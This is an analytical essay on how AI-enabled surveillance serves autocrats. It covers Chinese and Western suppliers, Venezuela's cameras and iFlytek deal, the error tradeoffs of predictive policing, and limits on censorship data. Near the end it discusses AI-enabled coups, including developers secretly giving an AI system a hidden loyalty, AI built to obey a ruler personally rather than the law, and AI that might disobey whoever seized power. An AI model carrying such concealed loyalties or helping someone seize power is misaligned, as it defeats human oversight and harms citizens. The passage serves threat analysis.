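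Results from democracies fit this argument. Carter and Carter found that elected governments were less likely to use Huawei equipment for repression where courts worked, the press was free and citizens were well organized. Where these checks were weak, shutdowns and social media monitoring were the most common abuses. Their example of the checks working is Costa Rica, the fourth-largest recipient. Its president quietly set up a unit that gathered citizens' confidential data from other agencies, but soon disbanded it after prosecutors raided his offices in 2020. Carter and Carter don't link the unit to Huawei equipment, so the case concerns how institutions punish misuse of data in general.

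Uganda's experience fits less well with the view that sellers matter little. Feldstein had said the country lacked the trained analysts that surveillance requires. In 2018, according to a *Wall Street Journal* investigation that Carter and Carter cite, Ugandan police put spyware on the phone of Bobi Wine, a musician who had become the leading opponent of President Yoweri Museveni. They then asked Huawei engineers who shared their office to help operate it, and the engineers reportedly helped them read his encrypted messages and track his location. Huawei denied the report. If the report is accurate, the company supplied skills that the police lacked, and counting cameras would not measure that kind of help.

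Uganda started with 20 cameras at 10 places in Kampala, and in 2019 it contracted with Huawei for a $126 million facial recognition system. Its constitution nominally protects privacy, but new laws gave the government wide powers to intercept communications and prosecute people for what they write online. In Zambia, Huawei staff reportedly gave similar help against journalists under President Edward Lungu, who had come to power in an election and lost the next one in 2021.

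### Venezuela

Venezuela has bought Chinese surveillance technology for two decades, and for much of that time it got little for its money. In 2013 the government announced a $1.2 billion project with the Chinese company CEIEC to install 30,000 cameras in sixteen cities. The head of the camera network counted only 3,920 working cameras in June 2025, according to *Watch the Watchers* (Azpúrua and Puyosa, 2026), a report for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. By December the interior minister was claiming about 7,000.

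A camera network that falls far short of the plan can still aid repression. The same minister said that cameras played a "key role in identifying protesters" after the fraudulent presidential election of July 2024. Security forces detained about 2,400 people in the crackdown. They also encouraged citizens to report opponents through a mobile app, searched social media and went door to door, so it is impossible to say how many arrests depended on cameras.

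Opposition politicians buy the same equipment, and it can help a national government repress people even when the local government has no wish to. Chacao, a district of Caracas, has at least 310 cameras, and its opposition mayor has boasted of their facial recognition. Azpúrua and Puyosa found no technical link to the national network, but the central government can request the footage. In 2022, security forces detained activists within hours after they painted opposition slogans in Chacao, and civil society groups gathered evidence that the cameras had helped.

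The newest deal would add AI with uses well beyond cameras. In July 2025 Venezuela's government signed a memorandum with iFlytek, a Chinese company that supplies language models to China's censors and courts. Infobae's *Un informe reveló cómo Venezuela busca sumar inteligencia artificial china* (2026) calls it Venezuela's first known agreement to acquire Chinese AI capability rather than hardware alone. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute's *Warning signals* (2026) warns that Venezuela could become one of the first countries outside China to use such models for surveillance. They could automate censorship or combine the government's databases into a risk profile of each citizen.

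So far this is only a plan. According to Cyber Daily's *Venezuela could become test case for Chinese AI surveillance, report warns* (2026), ASPI's researchers found no public evidence that Chinese AI is operating in Venezuela's surveillance system. They presumably mean the new language models, since Azpúrua and Puyosa describe Chinese cameras with facial recognition already in use. ANKASAM's *China-Venezuela Artificial Intelligence Partnership* lists health care, education and agriculture as the fields the agreement covers. ASPI infers a surveillance purpose from what Venezuelan officials have said they want and from laws that would allow it. Given the history of the cameras, the officials may not get such a system working soon.

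US forces captured President Nicolás Maduro in January 2026, but the surveillance network he built was still fully operational the following month. Delcy Rodríguez, who had negotiated the iFlytek agreement as his vice president, became acting president with American backing and inherited the network, along with whatever advantage its imported equipment had given him.

### Suppliers outside China

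Venezuela also relied on non-Chinese companies. The Spanish company Telefónica reported that official interception orders affected more than 1.5 million mobile lines there in 2021. Citizen Lab, a Canadian research group, traced control servers for the German spyware FinFisher to Caracas. Worldwide, about three quarters of surveillance AI deals in autocracies and weak democracies involve suppliers from outside China. Beraja and colleagues recorded, for example, a sale from Israel to Brazil's federal police and one from Germany to China, for security on the Hong Kong-Zhuhai-Macau Bridge.

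American companies also helped to build the system that China now exports. In September 2025 the Associated Press (AP) published an investigation based on leaked emails, confidential documents and interviews with more than 100 people. AP reporter Dake Kang wrote that American firms, above all IBM, "to a large degree designed and built China's surveillance state". The firms have said that they did not know how customers used their products or were not responsible for that use. But the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's account of the investigation cites marketing material in which IBM, Dell, Cisco and Seagate pitched their technology to Chinese police as a way to control citizens.

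Chinese police still depend partly on American technology. Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia and Intel chips remained critical to Chinese policing systems, and that contracts to maintain older American software and equipment were widespread, often through third parties. This weakens the claim that a purely Chinese model is spreading abroad. It also means that the United States has had some influence over the supply, though it has used little of that influence.

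### Export restrictions

CNAS proposed export restrictions in December 2019, before most of this evidence existed. Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2024) have since made an economic case for regulation. They compare surveillance AI to pollution because people who have no part in the sale lose their civil liberties. The trade study suggests modeling regulation on existing rules for goods with both civilian and military uses, or for goods made with child labor.

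Export controls by any one country would achieve little. American firms make about 0.8 of the average 8.5 deals in autocracies and weak democracies, so controls on American exporters would cover roughly a tenth of them. Even if China did the same, which is unlikely, almost two thirds would remain uncovered. Effective restrictions would have to include at least the European and Israeli suppliers.

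The United States blacklisted the Chinese firm iFlytek in 2019 by adding it to the Entity List. The listing restricts what American companies may sell to iFlytek but does not stop iFlytek from selling to others, and Venezuela signed with the company in 2025.

Carter and Carter's results support rules that depend on who is buying, since the same equipment had different effects in autocracies and democracies. A regulator could check whether the buyer has independent courts and a free press. It could also be most careful in years of unrest, based on the trade study's evidence. The rules should also be narrow. A ban on all Huawei equipment would deprive poor countries of cheap telephone networks, while a ban on facial recognition for police, or on devices that filter internet traffic, would do them much less harm.

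ASPI recommends that Washington press Venezuela's acting president, Rodríguez, to cancel the iFlytek agreement, dismantle parts of the existing system and publish the government's surveillance contracts. That might work because Rodríguez depends on American support. Museveni and most other buyers do not owe their position to the United States, so they would have less reason to agree.

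## Does AI help autocrats more than their opponents and democracies?

A government that wants to arrest organizers before they act has to predict who they are, and some of its predictions will be wrong. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) argue in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* that AI cannot eliminate these mistakes. A program that predicts threats gives each person a risk score, and someone must decide how high a score makes a person a suspect. A low threshold catches more real opponents but produces more false positives, and the people wrongly flagged may turn against the regime. A high threshold produces fewer false positives but more false negatives, real opponents who escape notice and can organize. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the autocrat's "calibration dilemma".

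### Few organizers, many false alarms

An invented example shows the size of the problem. Suppose a country has 10 million adults, 1,000 of whom organize protests, and the police can set their program in two ways:

| Setting | Organizers flagged | Organizers missed | Harmless people flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose: catches 90% of organizers, wrongly flags 1% of everyone else | 900 | 100 | 99,990 |
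| Strict: catches 50% of organizers, wrongly flags 0.01% of everyone else | 500 | 500 | about 1,000 |

At the loose setting, the program wrongly flags only 1 percent of harmless people. But harmless people outnumber organizers by almost 10,000 to one, so fewer than one in 100 of the people it flags is an organizer. At the strict setting, one in three flagged people is an organizer, but the program misses half the organizers.

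How serious a false positive is depends on what the police do next. If they detain everyone the loose setting flags, they lock up about 100,000 innocent people. If they only take a closer look, the consequences are far less serious. Suppose a second program checks everyone the first one flagged, with the same error rates as the loose setting and mistakes unrelated to the first program's. Together, the two programs would flag 810 organizers and about 1,000 harmless people, which is 310 more organizers than the strict setting catches for the same number of false positives. Real programs would do worse, because someone whose phone records look suspicious may also have suspicious-looking messages, but language models make a second check inexpensive.

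Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI is good at sorting leads for human officers and at recognizing people already in police files. Moscow's metro surveillance system identified the activist Nikolay Glukhin after he demonstrated alone in 2019, which required no prediction. Glukhin won his case at the European Court of Human Rights in 2023, but by then Russia no longer recognized the court.

The researchers go too far when they say that no amount of computing power can change the arithmetic. Their claim is true of a program with fixed error rates, but a better program has lower ones. One that caught 90 percent of organizers and wrongly flagged 0.01 percent of everyone else would find 900 organizers and about 1,000 false positives. The police would still face a tradeoff, but a much less severe one.

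Their other reasons for doubting that better AI will solve the problem are stronger. People change their behavior once they know what the police look for. Protesters in Hong Kong used umbrellas, masks and laser pointers against cameras, and others leave their phones at home or talk in code. A program trained on last year's behavior then looks for the wrong signs. Officials also distort the data, hiding alerts when their superiors want stability and inflating them when their superiors want vigilance.

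### China's protests in 2022

The main case in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* is China's "zero-COVID" policy. An app called the Health Code gave each person a green, yellow or red status, which could determine whether they were allowed to travel, enter public places or leave home. People with red codes often got no clear explanation and had no workable way to appeal. Officials in Henan province reportedly turned bank depositors' codes red to stop them from traveling to a protest. In November 2022, crowds in several cities held up blank sheets of paper, which had no words for censors to detect. The government announced a sweeping relaxation of the policy on December 7. Anastasopoulos and Lian describe this as "threshold whiplash," in which a government tightens control until the backlash forces it to loosen abruptly.

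The protests show that heavy control can provoke people, but they are weak evidence about prediction errors. The Health Code was meant to measure the risk of infection, not dissent. Officials in Henan reportedly changed the codes on purpose; they were not misled by a program. A lockdown angers people whether or not the app has classified them correctly.

Jennifer Pan, a Stanford scholar of Chinese political communication, offered a simpler explanation in an interview with Truex in *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?* The lockdowns, she said, disrupted daily life for a large share of the population. She expects little opposition if surveillance harms only a few people while most see less street crime. This fits Xinjiang, where the burden fell mostly on a minority. Pan has also argued that Chinese officials' incentives lead them to tolerate many false positives, up to the point of mass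 internment, to avoid false negatives. Officials with those incentives would choose the loose setting.

Molly Roberts, a political scientist at the University of California, San Diego, added in the same interview that more accurate surveillance might cause less backlash and so strengthen the system. The calibration dilemma therefore matters most to a ruler whose mistakes harm people he cannot risk angering, and it should matter less as the programs improve.

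### What frightened people do not say

Repression can also make the programs less accurate, because people who fear the state hide what they think. *Spirals of Delusion* (Farrell, Newman and Wallace 2022) uses this argument against the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who holds that AI favors tyranny by letting a central authority process all of a country's information. Machine learning improves by comparing its predictions with what happens. An online shop, for example, soon learns whether a customer bought the product. A dictator has no free elections, critical press or legal opposition to show him whether a policy is working, and his officials have reasons to falsify the numbers.

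Farrell and colleagues give China's campaign against rural poverty as one example. Xi Jinping presented it as a victory for big data and AI, but later acknowledged that some officials had moved villagers into city apartments to meet their targets. Police data can mislead in a similar way. A program trained on arrest records will send officers after the groups they already arrest most, and the new arrests will seem to confirm its predictions. Democracies have this problem too, but the people affected there can complain publicly with some chance of success. Farrell and colleagues warn that in an autocracy, AI may create a false appearance of consensus that lasts until discontent erupts.

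In *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be*, Farrell (2023) called the earlier essay's arguments "plausibility claims" and cited a test by Eddie Yang, then a doctoral student. Yang scored 10 million Weibo posts with a Chinese social media company's model for detecting politically sensitive content, then examined how well AI could learn to censor from such material. Adding more posts from the censored network barely helped, but adding posts by Chinese speakers on Twitter, who could write more freely, improved accuracy significantly.

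Yang reports in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control* that an AI program's accuracy falls as repression increases, especially during political crises. In quiet times people censor themselves, so the program is trained on few examples of the most dangerous language. When people start to use that language in a crisis, the program fails to recognize it, at the time the government most needs it to.

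Foreign data can only partly replace what censorship suppresses, because Chinese speakers abroad do not write as people in China would if they were free to. Nathan Law, an exiled Hong Kong activist, notes in a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment (2026) that users also keep inventing homophones, puns and euphemisms to get past the censors. Yang and Roberts (2023) warn in *The Authoritarian Data Problem* that censorship and propaganda can also affect AI developed in democracies, because developers there train on text from authoritarian countries.

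Yang's result concerns the censorship of written posts. It has little bearing on facial recognition, which can match a face to an identity photo without any information about the person's opinions. This may be one reason facial recognition seems to have reduced unrest in China even though the state has trouble learning what its citizens think.

Newer language models may also have made the problem smaller, because they learn from text written all over the world, including much of the kind of material that improved Yang's results. The closest recent test, *Is DeepSeek a New Voice Among LLMs in Public Opinion Simulation?* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2025), had Chinese and American models predict how people in both countries answered surveys. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, failed to capture what poorer Chinese people and those without a college education thought about capitalism, but it was the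 best of the models at predicting Chinese views on foreign aid and individualism. The study did not measure hidden opposition, and the failure on capitalism could mean that poorer people write less online.

China also requires companies to censor the models they offer to the public. Pan was using DeepSeek to plan a trip to the Great Wall when the conversation reached Mao Zedong and the whole chat vanished, including the ticket information. Roberts pointed out that a model that handles politics badly would be bad at censorship. But many Chinese models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and modify them. Pan sees this as good news for citizens, who can remove some of the political restrictions, but the police can remove them too.

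Automation could even ease part of the problem that Farrell and colleagues describe. Roberts noted that a government that analyzes information by machine depends less on people with interests of their own. A camera feed that goes straight to Beijing, for example, bypasses a mayor who wants a promotion. But the feed shows only what people do in front of the camera, so a ruler still has to guess whether they would support him in a crisis.

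### Who has gained so far?

Feldstein and Joshi (2026) report in *The Disruptive Politics of AI* that the average digital repression score across countries rose from 0.12 in 2021 to 0.16 in 2025. The number of countries above the average grew from 86 to 91, even though the average had risen. Repression intensified in China, Russia, North Korea, Turkmenistan and Myanmar, but scores also rose in countries that had historically done little of it, including the United States, Argentina and Italy.

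Feldstein and Joshi call AI "a big factor" in the rise in repression. They write that mainly a few repressive states used it in 2021, but that it is now widespread and cheap enough for governments with limited resources. Software agents can search messages, bank records, location data and drone footage far faster than human officers. This mechanism is plausible, but it can't be confirmed from the scores, because they also count repression that needs no AI. Feldstein and Joshi also say that elected leaders have turned against democratic norms since taking office. Such leaders would probably have increased repression with whatever tools they had.

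Government opponents have had successes over the same period. In Hungary, which had become increasingly autocratic, a powerful incumbent lost an election after critics exposed corruption and reached voters through channels the state did not control. In Nepal and Bangladesh, young protesters organized through smartphones and social media and forced their leaders from office. Bangladesh is one of the countries where Feldstein had expected surveillance tools to achieve little.

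Attributing these victories to AI is no easier than attributing the rise in repression to it. Phones and social media were already helping to bring down governments in 2011, and corruption and nepotism gave people a reason to act. Three successes also can't show how many other movements failed because of police surveillance.

China's record is also ambiguous. Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026), in *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*, cite the China Dissent Monitor, which has recorded a continuing rise in public dissent as digital control has deepened. People still protest over unpaid wages, seized land and polluted water. But Carrozza and colleagues acknowledge that dissent might have risen faster without digital control. Local protests about wages also do not necessarily endanger the national leadership.

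AI might help autocrats' opponents more in the future. Roberts suggests that it could do some of the work of the civil society groups that China has largely crushed. A citizen could use it to search millions of government documents for evidence of corruption, or to prepare a court case against a local government. The citizen wouldn't have to gather a group of people, which is one of the things the police look for, but would still need a court willing to hear the case.

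Governments have more money than activists, who have to choose between imperfect AI tools. Anastasopoulos and Lian note that American companies often keep their most capable models on their own servers, so activists who use these models must send the companies sensitive data and could lose access at any time. The open models activists could run themselves often come from China and may contain restrictions that are hard to detect.

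Carrozza and colleagues think AI helps leaders most while they are still dismantling a democracy. China spent decades building networks of neighborhood committees and local police stations before it added AI. A would-be autocrat elsewhere can now buy parts of that system ready-made. The inference is reasonable, but a purchased system may not work, as Venezuela's broken cameras show, and strong courts and a free press can limit how a government uses it.

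Established democracies can misuse AI as well. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) argues that AI did not create authoritarian practices, which occur under every kind of government, but that it extends their reach, lowers their cost and makes it harder to hold anyone responsible. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, wrote that it may be legal for the US government to record every conversation in public places. Sorting through the recordings used to be impractical, but AI could use them to estimate the loyalties of most citizens. Amodei proposed new civil liberties laws to prevent this.

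### Rulers who no longer need people

Amodei's larger worry in the essay is that AI could replace the people who carry out a ruler's orders. Even the harshest ruler depends on soldiers to shoot, police to make arrests and officials to keep records, and there are limits to what many of them will do. If they refuse, the ruler may fall. Feldstein argued in 2019 that surveillance software reduces the number of police a ruler must trust. Amodei imagines that number falling close to zero, with AI reading all communications and millions of autonomous armed drones following citizens around. Such a regime might never fall, however many people hated it.

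The argument does not depend on AI predicting dissent accurately. A ruler whose machines always carry out orders can survive a great deal of backlash, so false positives harm him less. He also has less need to know what people think if they cannot remove him. Most of the limits described by Anastasopoulos and Lian, and by Farrell and colleagues, matter because angry citizens can still threaten the regime.

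The danger also applies to democracies because they rely on the same human safeguard. A president who wants to ignore an election result needs soldiers and civil servants to go along, and many would not. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could let a small group seize power even in an established democracy, because it could do the work of the people whose cooperation a coup has always required. A head of government could have military AI built to obey him personally rather than the law. Developers could also give an AI system a loyalty that nobody else detects.

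The best objection, from Lian's *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* (2026), is that "seeing is not enforcing". AI can find a dissident, but a regime still needs people to make the arrest, and they can shirk, defect or disobey. Iran, for example, had installed AI-driven street cameras to catch women who broke the dress code, but in January 2026 millions of people joined the largest protests there since 1979. The regime's survival depended on armed men who were willing to shoot. According to Anastasopoulos and Lian, it used live ammunition and foreign militias, and may have killed more than 30,000 people.

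Lian's objection is strong against claims about today's autocracies. It is weaker against Amodei and against Davidson and colleagues, who describe machines that could replace the armed men. Their argument depends on robots and drones that can police a whole country and on AI that can run a government, neither of which exists yet. If they are built, Lian's objection will hold only as long as the machines still need people to operate, supply and repair them.

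A participant in an online discussion of *AI-enabled coups* raised a different difficulty. Someone who seizes power with AI has to trust it and cannot easily use people to control it. The AI might disobey, just as the soldiers it replaced might have. That risk could deter a cautious general, but it offers citizens little comfort, since an AI that turned on the ruler would not necessarily return power to them.

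Pan pointed out that rulers who rely on another country's models could also lose access to them if the Chinese government or an American company cut them off. A government that had downloaded an open-weight model and had its own computers to run it could keep using it. Still, the risk of being cut off suggests that the countries best placed to replace human enforcers are those that build the most capable AI themselves, currently the United States and China.
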